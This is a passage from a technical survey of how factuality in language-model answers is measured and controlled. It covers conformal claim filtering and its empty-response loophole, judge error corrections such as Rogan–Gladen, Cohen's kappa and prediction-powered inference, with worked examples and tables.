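The paper's main score, which excludes supported extras and gives partial credit for details, shows a gain of 0.034. Almost all of that gain therefore depends on how the evaluator treats the extras, and very little on partial credit. Excluding the extras is defensible, since a physician may have left out a diagnosis because of patient history the model never saw. But Lee and colleagues note that their test for a supported extra resembles the check the system uses to choose which specialist diagnoses to add. The system had therefore already filtered its additions by something close to the scoring rule, which makes the smaller gain harder to dismiss.

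*EarlyDx* allows a similar comparison across more systems. A language model classed 32.7% of 242,729 recorded diagnoses as supported by the admission records, 37.0% as partly supported and 30.4% as unsupported. A diagnosis is partly supported if the evidence is indirect, such as a home medication that suggests a chronic disease. The main score counts a prediction that matches a partly supported diagnosis as an error. Li and colleagues also recalculated the main score without these predictions, and they report another score that adds partly supported diagnoses to the reference list.

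| System | F1, counted as errors | Change if excluded | F1, counted in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the task | 0.51 | +0.013 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.40 | +0.007 | 0.36 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.37 | +0.004 | 0.31 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.32 | not reported | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.28 | +0.006 | 0.31 |
| Nemotron-550B | 0.25 | +0.005 | 0.21 |

Excluding predictions that matched partly supported diagnoses changed the scores little and did not change the order of the five recalculated systems. Counting those diagnoses in full moved Claude Opus 4.8 from well below MedGemma-4B to well above it, and level with GLM-5.2. Exclusion only stops some predictions from counting as errors, whereas full counting also penalizes systems for missing partly supported diagnoses. Claude named almost six diagnoses per patient and found 57% of the partly supported ones, while MedGemma found 9%. A ranking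 that stays the same under exclusion can therefore still change when the evaluator expects systems to report diagnoses that the evidence only suggests.

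## Removing claims to meet a target error rate

An operator can let a system answer in full and then delete the claims most likely to be unsupported, whereas the systems in the last section withheld content while writing their answers. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) set the cut-off for deletion so that a chosen share of responses, such as 90%, contain no unsupported claims. They adapted conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to limit a system's errors without assuming anything about how the system works.

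### From claim scores to a cut-off

The method has five steps:

1. Collect the system's responses to n questions, split them into claims, and have people label each claim as supported or unsupported. These responses are the calibration set.
2. Give every claim a score that should be higher for claims more likely to be supported.
3. In each calibration response, find the highest score of any unsupported claim. Call this V. If a response has no unsupported claims, its V is minus infinity.
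4. Sort the n values of V from lowest to highest and take the kth as the cut-off, where k is (n + 1) × the target, rounded up.
5. In each new response, delete every claim that does not score above the cut-off, and merge the rest into readable text.

Suppose nine calibration responses have V values of minus infinity, 0.20, 0.35, 0.41, 0.50, 0.58, 0.66, 0.79 and 0.93. A new response has three claims, with scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60.

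| Target | k | Cut-off | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.79 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 95% | 10 | none high enough | 0 |

At a 95% target, the method has to use the tenth value, but there are only nine, so it deletes every claim. That target requires at least 19 calibration responses.

The proof ranks the new response's V together with the n calibration values. If the new response comes from the same source as the calibration responses, its V is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. The chance that it is no higher than the kth calibration value is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least the target. When it is no higher, the cut-off removes every unsupported claim in the new response. The guarantee holds even for random scores, but poor scores raise the cut-off, which removes more supported claims.

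### What the guarantee covers

The method guarantees that, with at least the target probability, every remaining claim is supported. If no two values of V are the same, the probability exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). This probability is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new question. The share of answers with only supported claims may fall below the target for an operator who calibrates once and uses the same cut-off for months, or for users who ask about one difficult subject.

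Mohri and Hashimoto checked the guarantee by repeatedly splitting 50 labelled responses in half, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The share of fully supported responses matched the target on average, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 responses.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. It also assumes that merging adds no claims and that the labels are right, which they may not be when a language model supplies them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the guarantee without exchangeability. When they set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to other models' responses, the share of fully supported responses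 could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share also fell when they replaced some true claims in the test responses with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but many more responses then lost all their claims.

In the original 2024 experiments, Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim by how often it recurred in five more GPT-4 responses to the same question. On short biographies, filtering raised the share of fully supported responses from roughly 25–30% to 80% and kept about half of the claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, it raised the share from 78% to 93% and removed about a quarter of the claims. But it removed every claim from a biography of a Colombian high jumper, leaving the user with only a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to try a search engine.

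### Empty responses count as fully supported

A response with no claims contains no unsupported ones, so the high jumper's biography counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, separate such cases from useful answers. Let N mean that a response keeps at least one claim, and S that every claim it keeps is supported. Then:

P(S) = 1 − P(N) + P(N) × P(S | N)

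The guarantee covers only the sum of 1 − P(N), the share of empty responses, and P(N) × P(S | N), the share that are both non-empty and fully supported.

If blank responses count as fully supported, a filter can meet a target without examining any claims. Suppose 65% of a system's unfiltered responses are fully supported. Blanking 86% of them at random would raise the full-support rate to 95%, but only about 9% of users would get a fully supported answer.

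Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the share of non-empty responses and the support rate among those responses. They also check whether the claims left after filtering contain enough correct information to answer the question, because a remaining claim can be true but useless. They repeat this check on only the responses that were sufficient before filtering, to separate the filter's effect from the model's own omissions.

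### Rehman and Yeh's results

Rehman and Yeh tested the method in October 2026 on systems that can search up to three times before answering. They used two models, GPT-6 Luna and the much older Llama 3.1 8B, and 60 questions each from the Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA datasets. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. For each model and dataset, they randomly split the 60 responses into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and averaged the results over 100 such splits.

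These are the results for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions. The last three columns are calculated from the published averages, so they are approximate.

| Target | Responses with any claim left | Fully supported, of those | "Full support" overall | Supported answers per 100 questions | Answers with an unsupported claim per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65% | 65% | 65 | 35 |
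| 80% | 79% | 78% | 83% | 62 | 17 |
| 85% | 63% | 82% | 89% | 52 | 11 |
| 90% | 51% | 85% | 92% | 43 | 8 |
| 92.5% | 36% | 86% | 95% | 31 | 5 |
| 95% | 17% | 89% | 98% | 15 | 2 |

At the 95% target, "full support" reaches 98%, but 83 of those 98 percentage points come from empty responses. The share of questions that get a non-empty, fully supported answer falls from about 65% to about 15%.

As the target rises, filtering loses many more supported answers for each error it avoids. Going from no filter to the 80% target loses about 3 supported answers and avoids 17 with an unsupported claim, so it is worthwhile at an error penalty of only 0.2. Going from 92.5% to 95% loses about 15 supported answers to avoid 3 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least five times as much harm as a supported one does good. The true break-even penalties are higher, because these figures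 ignore the claims missing from the answers that remain. At the 95% target, the non-empty answers kept about 62% of their claims on average.

The filter did better than random deletion. Randomly keeping 17% of the unfiltered responses would give about 11 supported answers per 100 questions instead of 15, and about 6 bad ones instead of 2.

The other combinations lost less, but the loss was large in most of them. These are the results at the 95% target:

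| Model and dataset | Responses with any claim left | Fully supported, of those | "Full support" overall | Questions with a supported answer: no filter → filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 95% | 98% | 81% → 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 89% | 98% | 65% → 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 96% | 98% | 85% → 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39% | 93% | 97% | 71% → 36% |
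| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21% | 91% | 98% | 65% → 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60% | 95% | 97% | 67% → 57% |

Overall "full support" is nearly the same in every row, but the share of questions with a supported answer ranges from 15% to 57%. In four of the six rows, fewer than 95% of the non-empty answers were fully supported, though the shortfall was sometimes slight. The target therefore does not guarantee the rate of full support among the answers a user sees. The two models' rates are not directly comparable because each model labelled its own claims.

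The small calibration set makes the strictest results especially uncertain. With 30 responses and a 95% target, k is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, rounded up to 30, so the cut-off is the highest score of any unsupported claim in the calibration set. A single high-scoring mistake or wrong label can therefore determine how much every user receives. A new response has about a 30-in-31 chance (97%) of containing no unsupported claims after the cut-off is applied, which largely explains why overall support is so similar across the six rows.

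At the 92.5% target, the cut-off is the second-highest value of V. Moving it to the highest value halved the share of non-empty responses for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions. The 100 splits don't remove this sensitivity because they reuse the same 60 responses. In about half of the splits, the highest-scoring unsupported claim across all 60 sets the cut-off. With 300 calibration responses, the cut-off would be the 286th value, and the 14 most extreme values would no longer matter. The results would be steadier and probably a little less strict, but the scores would be no better at identifying unsupported claims.

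### Separate limits for two kinds of error

A single target can also hide which kinds of error remain. In July 2026 Wagner proposed separate limits on answering questions that have no proper answer and on answering other questions wrongly. The proposal applies to whole answers instead of individual claims. It uses one score for whether the question is answerable and another for confidence in the answer, and the system responds only if both are high enough.

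Wagner set the error limits at 15% of unanswerable questions and 50% of the answerable questions that the model would get wrong. The procedure chose both cut-offs on one set of questions and checked them on another. It certified a system only if statistical upper bounds on both error rates were within the limits, with 90% confidence that both bounds held. This guarantee applies to the particular cut-offs the operator will use, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto's applies to an average over possible calibration sets.

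With Llama 3.1 8B, the two-score system kept 75% of the correct answers the model could give, while a single confidence cut-off that met the same limits kept 31%. A confidence cut-off strict enough to block unanswerable questions also blocks many correct answers. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the two-score system kept 47%, and the single cut-off failed certification. Combining the two scores into one kept 81% with Llama but failed certification with the larger model. These percentages are based on only 16 correct answers for Llama and 17 for the larger model.

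The two-score system failed certification on the other three models. The 50% limit on wrong answers is also lenient. Llama 3.1 8B answers about 42% of answerable questions correctly, so for every 100 such questions, a system within the limit could give about 32 right answers and 29 wrong ones. No stricter limit could be certified for any model. Each certification set had only about 20 questions that the model got wrong, and even withholding all 20 answers would show only that the system lets through less than about 14% of wrong answers.

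The gain in coverage may also depend on the test questions. Wagner's answerability score, which is computed from the model's internal activity, was nearly perfect on the main question set, but a simple classifier given only the words of the questions did almost as well. The internal score was much weaker on real Reddit questions, some of which had false premises. Systems that answered no more than 15% of the false-premise questions answered only 9–25% of the sound ones.

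### Would better scores keep more content?

Supporters of conformal filtering can reply that these losses come from the scores. Mohri and Hashimoto expected their method to improve with better estimates of a model's uncertainty. A perfect score would rank every supported claim above every unsupported one, so the filter would not need to delete any supported claims.

The score that Rehman and Yeh used could be much better. For each retrieved passage, it multiplies the passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, then takes the highest result. A passage about the right subject can resemble a false claim as closely as a true one. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of claims kept from 63% to 11%, but the share of kept claims that were supported rose only from 87% to 90%. In their earlier study, *Conformal Factuality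 Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), raising the target from 85% to 95% for Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary retrieval even lowered the supported share, from 91% to 87%.

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, provide the best evidence for the supporters' reply. They prove that, under certain conditions, as a filter's scores approach the claims' true probabilities, the share of claims it keeps approaches the share it would keep with ideal scores. Their system, MACI, combines scores from three language models. Instead of testing each claim separately, it compares a running product of the claims' estimated probabilities with a cut-off. If four claims have estimated probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80, the products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.74, and a cut-off of 0.90 keeps the first three. MACI uses calibration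 data to set the actual cut-off separately for each group of questions.

The table shows the share of claims kept on a set of medical questions. All three methods met the targets to within about a percentage point.

| Target | Mohri and Hashimoto's method | Adaptive method by Cherian and colleagues | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

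Better scores account for only part of MACI's advantage, since MACI also uses the running product and separate cut-offs for groups. But when Noh and colleagues changed only the scores, from one model's to a plain average of several models' and then to a tuned combination, the share of claims kept rose each time, so the supporters are right that better scores help. MACI still deleted 70% of the medical claims at the 95% target and 87% of the biography claims.

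*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) trains the scores to keep more claims at a given target. On mathematics problems with a 97% target, this raised the average number of claims kept per response from 0.73 to 1.76, and the share of correct responses was within half a percentage point of the target. At some less strict targets, a hand-designed score kept more claims than the trained scores. A standard classifier, trained to label individual claims correctly, kept almost nothing at strict targets. Good average accuracy is not enough because the cut-off depends on the few unsupported claims with the highest scores. Using a larger model to score claims doesn't reliably help. Chen and colleagues found that a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did as well as language models that needed over 100 times as much computation. At strict targets,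 all of the scores kept few true claims.

Requiring every claim to be supported can remove most of a long answer even when the scores are accurate. Suppose each claim in a 40-claim answer independently has a 99% chance of being supported, and the scores are correct. Five claims have a 95.1% chance of all being supported, but six have only a 94.1% chance. If each response must meet a 95% target by itself, the system can keep only 5 of the 40 claims. To keep more, it would need new evidence about which claims are wrong.

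When one error in an answer does little harm, an operator can choose a less demanding target instead. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the average share of false claims among those kept. This is harder to control, because deleting claims can raise the share. If an answer has nine true claims and one false one, deleting five of the true ones raises the share from 10% to 20%. The method allows for this by starting from the strictest cut-off and relaxing it until the estimated risk reaches the limit. On medical questions, it kept at least as many true claims as two other methods with the same limit, and often many more. The guarantee is still only an average, and an operator would have to report empty responses separately, since they contain no false claims.

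### When a deleted claim supports another

Deleting claims one at a time can leave a gap in an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a mathematics problem about points on a straight line. The solution works out the slope in two ways and then sets the two expressions equal. Mohri and Hashimoto's method deleted the second expression but kept the step that used it. Every remaining step was correct, but a reader could no longer follow the solution.

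Rubin-Toles and colleagues require each remaining claim to follow from the question, accepted facts and the claims kept before it. They ask GPT-4o to map which claims depend on which, then consider only sets in which each claim appears with all the claims it depends on. They calibrate the cut-off on these whole sets. Deleting unsupported claims first and then any that depend on them also produces coherent answers, but it tends to delete more than the target requires.

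On mathematics problems, their method made 90% of responses correct and coherent while keeping close to 80% of the claims. The coherent text was also a better starting point for completing a solution. GPT models got 28% of the problems wrong when they started from scratch. With a 90% target, their error rate was about 17% when they completed solutions filtered claim by claim, and about 11% when they completed coherent ones. But only 64% of the error-free filtered solutions contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the original method, so a coherent response can still lack the answer the user asked for.

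The approach depends on the map of dependencies. GPT-4o had difficulty mapping long solutions, and its maps for biographies made no sense, because most facts about a person don't follow from one another. Ordinary prose can have a different kind of dependency, in which one claim limits another. For example, an assistant might write that a student visa allows paid work, then add that the limit is 20 hours a week during term. If the second claim scores below the cut-off and is removed, the first is still true, supported and coherent, but a student who relies on it may take a job that breaks the visa's conditions.

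## How weak labels distort the measures

The filters in the last section took their cut-offs from labelled claims, and in several studies a language model supplied the labels. Careful human checking of thousands of claims is slow and expensive, so most evaluations rely partly on weak labels. Mistakes in them can enter at four points:

| Label | Usual source | What a mistake changes |
|---|---|---|
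| The verdict on a claim or answer | A judge | The number of errors |
| Whether a reply is an abstention | A judge or a phrase search | Coverage and selective risk |
| Whether a question is answerable | The way the dataset was built | Which abstentions count as over-withholding |
| The cost of an error | Language models' rankings of harm, as in UtilityBench | How much each error counts |

The abstention label can affect scores a great deal, even though it looks like the easiest of the four. Moon scored the final version of OLMo 3 at a threshold of 75% in two ways, once with a judge deciding which replies were abstentions and once with a search for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. The scores differed by 0.31 points, and the abstention rule alone accounted for 0.27 of that.

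The choice of grader also changed estimates of over-withholding. Based on the judge's grades, models at four checkpoints declined an estimated 10 more answerable questions per 100 abstentions than a confidence filter would. The estimate was about 30 with a rule-based grader, which used the phrase search and matched answers against a list. In a blind check of 240 random replies, the judge's grades matched the final labels 97% of the time and the rule-based grader's matched 84% of the time, so the lower estimate is more credible.

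### From the true rate to the observed rate

Let u be the true share of unsupported claims, d the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags d × u of all claims correctly and f × (1 − u) wrongly:

observed rate = d × u + f × (1 − u) = f + (d − f) × u

Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. If 2% of a system's claims are unsupported, the judge flags 1.6% of all claims correctly and 4.9% wrongly, for an observed rate of 6.5%. For a system with a true rate of 10%, the observed rate is 8% + 4.5% = 12.5%. The second system makes unsupported claims five times as often as the first, but it appears to make them less than twice as often.

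This judge would flag 5% of even a perfect system's claims as unsupported. It overstates the rate of unsupported claims for systems whose true rate is below 20% and understates it for those above 20%. At a true rate of 2%, about three-quarters of the flagged claims are in fact supported, and that share grows as the true rate falls.

The comparison is even less reliable if the judge's error rates differ between the two systems. Suppose both have a true rate of 10%, but one system's phrasing leads the judge to wrongly flag 10% of its supported claims instead of 5%. Its observed rate would be 17%, compared with 12.5% for the other system.

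### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the formula for u gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

u = (observed rate − f) / (d − f)

For the two systems above, it gives (6.5 − 5)/75 = 2% and (12.5 − 5)/75 = 10%. It works only if the evaluator knows d and f, usually from a sample that people have labelled carefully. It can fail in several ways:

- If the judge flags supported and unsupported claims equally often, d − f is zero and the verdicts carry no information. If d − f is merely small, the division magnifies every other error.
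- If the observed rate is below f or above d, the corrected rate is negative or above 100%.
- If the hand-labelled sample is small, the estimates of d and f may be far off.
- If the sample comes from a different system or subject, d and f may not apply.

A small validation sample can make a corrected rate very uncertain. In a medical example, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, corrected the results of a rapid HIV test given to 225 pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3%. In an earlier validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. The corrected rate would have been 5.6% if the test had wrongly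 flagged none of those 32 people, and below zero if it had flagged two.

Correcting two systems' scores with the same pair of error rates can rank the worse system higher. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Two judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind Qwen, and correcting them with shared error rates widened the gaps to 33 and 22 points.

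The judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. For Gemma, d − f was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting intervals were about 100 points wide. On mathematics questions, the judges' error rates for the two models were not detectably different, yet the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied.

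Error rates may also change with the material. Bouke measured how often a 14-billion-parameter judge gave a random unsupported sentence a worse score than a random supported one. It did so 85% and 88% of the time on two benchmarks, but 71% of the time on a third, which consists of short factual answers. An evaluator who measured d and f on one of the first two would probably make the wrong correction on the third.

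### Grading errors under a penalty

When the judge marks a wrong answer as right, the system earns 1 point instead of losing L, so the judge's error adds 1 + L points to the score. Marking a right answer as wrong subtracts the same amount. At L = 9, one such error changes the score by as much as 10 right answers would.

System C, with 10 right answers and no wrong ones, scores 0.10 at every penalty. If a judge marks one of those right answers as wrong, the system's score at L = 9 falls to (9 − 9)/100 = 0, the same as always abstaining. Moon's comparison of an external cut-off with the reply line was similarly sensitive to grading errors. At L = 3, the two differed by 0.016 points per question, or 8 points over 500 questions, and regrading two replies per checkpoint would erase that difference.

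A lenient judge favours the system that makes more mistakes. If the judge marks 10% of wrong answers as right and makes no other errors, System A appears to have 64 right and 36 wrong answers, and System B appears to have 57.4 right and 12.6 wrong. The penalty at which System B overtakes System A rises from about 0.15 to 0.28. At L = 3, System A's score rises by 0.16 and System B's by less than 0.06.

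### Mohammadi's judge checks

Mohammadi compared the judge's verdicts with blind hand labels in three rounds of 30 question parts each. The comparison used Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Round | Grading rules | Judge | Parts agreed on | κ |
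|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No verdict for added claims | claude-haiku-4-5 | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| 2 | Added-claim verdict introduced | claude-haiku-4-5 | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Clearer rules on what counts as a claim | claude-haiku-4-5 | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
| 3 | Same | claude-sonnet-5-5 | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

The judge and Mohammadi usually agreed on whether a response had answered a part, but they often disagreed on whether an answer had gone slightly beyond the material. The high figure from the first round is therefore weak evidence about the later rules, which require this harder distinction. The hand labels were also imperfect. Of the 12 disagreements in the second round, five were Mohammadi's mistakes and four were borderline cases.

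Mohammadi then had claude-sonnet-5-5 grade the same responses that claude-haiku-4-5 had graded:

| Measure and responses graded | claude-haiku-4-5 as judge | claude-sonnet-5-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Added claims, claude-haiku-4-5, no instruction | 25% | 56% |
| Added claims, llama3.1:8b, no instruction | 26% | 41% |
| Added claims, claude-haiku-4-5, with instruction | 2% | 17% |
| Added claims, llama3.1:8b, with instruction | 8% | 19% |
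| Boundary accuracy, claude-haiku-4-5, no instruction | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Boundary accuracy, llama3.1:8b, no instruction | 0.44 | 0.32 |

With the first judge, claude-haiku-4-5 led llama3.1:8b in boundary accuracy by 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.19. With the second, it was 0.02 behind, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.08. The second result shows that the apparent lead depended on the judge, but not that the models are equally good.

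The added-claim rate rose most for the first judge's own answers, so that judge may have been lenient towards them. But the two models also write differently, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Both judges come from the same family, so a judge from another developer might differ more.

Larger effects held with both judges. The instruction to use only the supplied material nearly eliminated unsupported claims on the parts that the material did not cover. For claude-haiku-4-5, the rate of such claims fell from 71% to 0% with one judge and from 85% to 2% with the other.

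### Why RAGAS penalized correct withholding

RAGAS faithfulness is the share of a response's statements that the supplied documents support. Suppose the admissions assistant makes four supported claims and adds that it can't tell whether the student's grade average is high enough. The documents don't contain that last statement, so RAGAS can count it as unsupported and give the response 80%. If the assistant had ignored the third question, it would have scored 100%, even though the reply would no longer tell the student what it couldn't determine.

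Mohammadi tested RAGAS on 20 hand-labelled responses, of which 15 contained an unsupported claim and five did not. RAGAS scored all 20 below 1. Treating any score below 1 as a failure therefore failed every response, which was correct for only 15. No cut-off separated the two groups. RAGAS counted statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported, along with advice and simple arithmetic on the supplied figures.

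An evaluator who uses RAGAS faithfulness on systems that can withhold answers should first remove sentences that only report missing information, then separately measure whether that information was actually missing.

### Moving the support cut-off

Even a grader that applies its rule perfectly can produce very different rates of unsupported claims, depending on how much evidence the rule requires. *PathGround* (Ye, 2026) tested this on a biology task. GPT-4.1 named the biological pathways suggested by lists of genes, without access to a database. A program then looked up each pathway's genes. It counted a claim as supported if at least three of the listed genes belonged to the pathway and the overlap was either statistically significant or at least 8% of the list.

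Ye rescored the same answers with different minimums:

| Genes required | GPT-4.1 | Random pathway names | Standard statistical method with database access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.6% | 7.4% | 99.5% |
| 3 (default) | 70.8% | 4.8% | 97.9% |
| 4 | 60.4% | 2.8% | 94.7% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 2.0% | 89.0% |

GPT-4.1's measured support fell from 85% to 50%, although its answers stayed the same. In one case, the list contained 15 genes involved in energy production and three from the interferon pathway, which is part of the immune system. GPT-4.1 named "Interferon Signaling", a pathway that includes two of the listed genes. That claim is unsupported under the default rule but would count as supported if the minimum were two genes.

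The other settings hardly mattered. Tightening the significance test from 5% to 1% left support at 70.8%, because an overlap of three genes is almost always significant. The three methods also ranked in the same order at every minimum. The test supports the conclusion that GPT-4.1 does far better than random naming and worse than the database method, but no single percentage describes how often its claims are supported.

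### Grading claim by claim or all at once

The best way to use a judge also depends on what "supported" means. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) asked judges to label a candidate answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported, given the question and a reference answer. Zhang used one prompt to have the judge split the candidate into claims and check each, and another to have it assess the whole answer against a list of criteria.

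On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, all four judges were 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate when grading the whole answer than when checking its claims one by one. Half of the candidate answers were copies of the reference, and the rest contained only the first half of the reference's short answers. Checking only the claims in the candidate misses omissions, and GPT-4.1 recognized just 16% of the incomplete answers this way. Splitting the reference into claims and checking whether the candidate covered each one worked best, with 87% to 98% accuracy across three judges.

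The result was different on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference. All four judges were slightly more accurate when they checked the candidate answer one claim at a time, though the gain was clear for only two.

The ASQA labels are weak because they come from how Zhang built the candidates. Zhang labelled 60 candidates from three datasets by hand and disagreed with nine of the constructed labels. All nine were incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang considered supported. For example, one candidate gave the date US states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but left out when Congress passed it.

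With the hand labels, claim-by-claim grading got 54 or 55 of the 60 right, depending on the judge, and whole-answer grading got 52 or 53. That difference is too small to show which method is better. But the reversal shows that an evaluator must decide whether omissions count before choosing a judge. Omissions should count in a measure of usable output but not in a count of unsupported claims.

### What a large study of judges found

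*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) draws on about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. For each verdict, a judge picked the better of two responses, so the error rates don't carry over to verdicts on single claims. The study still shows which checks can mislead.

A judge can score high on consistency by reliably repeating the same mistake. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the judges tested, at 0.992 where 1 is perfect, but it chose the response in one position in about 69% of comparisons, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

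A judge that does well on one benchmark may not do well on another. Judges' ranks changed by as many as 14 places between benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top three on all three benchmarks.

Norman and colleagues also warn against relying on raw agreement. On a benchmark called MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement explains only part of this gap, since with three equally likely verdicts, agreement of 80% to 85% would give a κ of about 0.70 to 0.78. Much of the rest probably arises because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, whereas κ appears to include them.

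They recommend κ as the main measure of a judge's reliability. It is better than raw agreement, especially when unsupported claims are rare. If 2% of claims are unsupported, a judge that never flags anything is right 98% of the time but has a κ of 0. But κ also changes with the mix of claims, even when the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge that catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones has a κ of 0.36 when 2% of claims are unsupported and about 0.68 when 10% are. The two error rates are more useful to report, because a reader can put them into the correction formula and can't work them out from κ alone.

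### Guarantees based on weak labels

A conformal filter sets its cut-off from the highest-scoring unsupported claim in each calibration response. If a judge decides which claims are unsupported, a 90% guarantee means that at least 90% of filtered responses will contain no claim that this judge would label unsupported. Those responses may still contain unsupported claims that the judge would miss.

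Suppose the judge would find a fault in exactly 10% of the filtered responses. If it catches 80% of unsupported claims and never flags a supported one, and each faulty response contains just one unsupported claim, then 12.5% of the responses are actually faulty. The true rate of full support is 87.5%, below the 90% target.

False flags have the opposite effect and can remove a lot of content. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of supported claims regardless of their scores, a response with three supported claims has a 14% chance of receiving at least one flag. To meet a 90% target, the filter would have to cut typical responses to about two claims, even if every claim were supported.

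A larger calibration set with the same judge would not help, because it would only make the filter match that judge's labels more closely. The problem may be worse when the judge also scores the claims, or is closely related to the model that does. A false claim with a high score would then tend to get a "supported" label too, so the filter would keep it.

Careful labels for the calibration set fix this, and they don't require checking every claim. The cut-off depends only on the highest-scoring unsupported claim in each response, so a person can check a response's claims from the highest score down and stop at the first unsupported one.

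### Combining a few hand labels with many judge labels

The simplest remedy is to hand-label a random sample and ignore the judge. This gives an unbiased estimate, but an imprecise one when unsupported claims are rare. If 2% of a system's claims are unsupported, a sample of 200 will contain only about four of them.

Prediction-powered inference uses the hand labels to measure how far the judge's rate is off, then subtracts that amount:

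estimate = judge's rate on the other claims − (judge's rate − human rate on the hand-labelled claims)

Suppose a judge flags 12.5% of 10,000 claims. On another 200 claims that people have labelled, the judge flags 13% and the people flag 10.5%, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. Subtracting this difference from 12.5% gives an estimate of 10%. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method doesn't require separate estimates of d and f.

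Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. A tuned version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative:

estimate = human rate on the hand-labelled claims + λ × (judge's rate on the other claims − judge's rate on the hand-labelled claims)

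At λ = 1 this is the plain method, and at λ = 0 it uses only the hand labels. The next table applies the variance formulas to the judge that catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones, with 200 hand-labelled claims and 10,000 others. The margins are approximate 95% intervals in percentage points.

| Method | True rate 2% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 6.5 ± 0.5 | 12.5 ± 0.6 |
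| Hand labels alone | 2 ± 1.9 | 10 ± 4.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2 ± 4.2 | 10 ± 4.6 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 2 ± 3.2 | 10 ± 3.6 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 2 ± 1.8 | 10 ± 3.1 |

The judge alone gives the narrowest intervals, but both exclude the true rate. Of the other methods, the tuned one is the most precise. At a true rate of 10%, it does as well as about 370 hand labels alone. At 2%, the judge adds almost nothing because most of its flags are wrong.

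These margins assume that claims are independent, but errors in the same answer often occur together, so real margins would usually be wider. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library for these methods. It lists a version that works with group averages instead, as well as versions that combine several judges or choose which items to hand-label based on the cost of human and machine labels.

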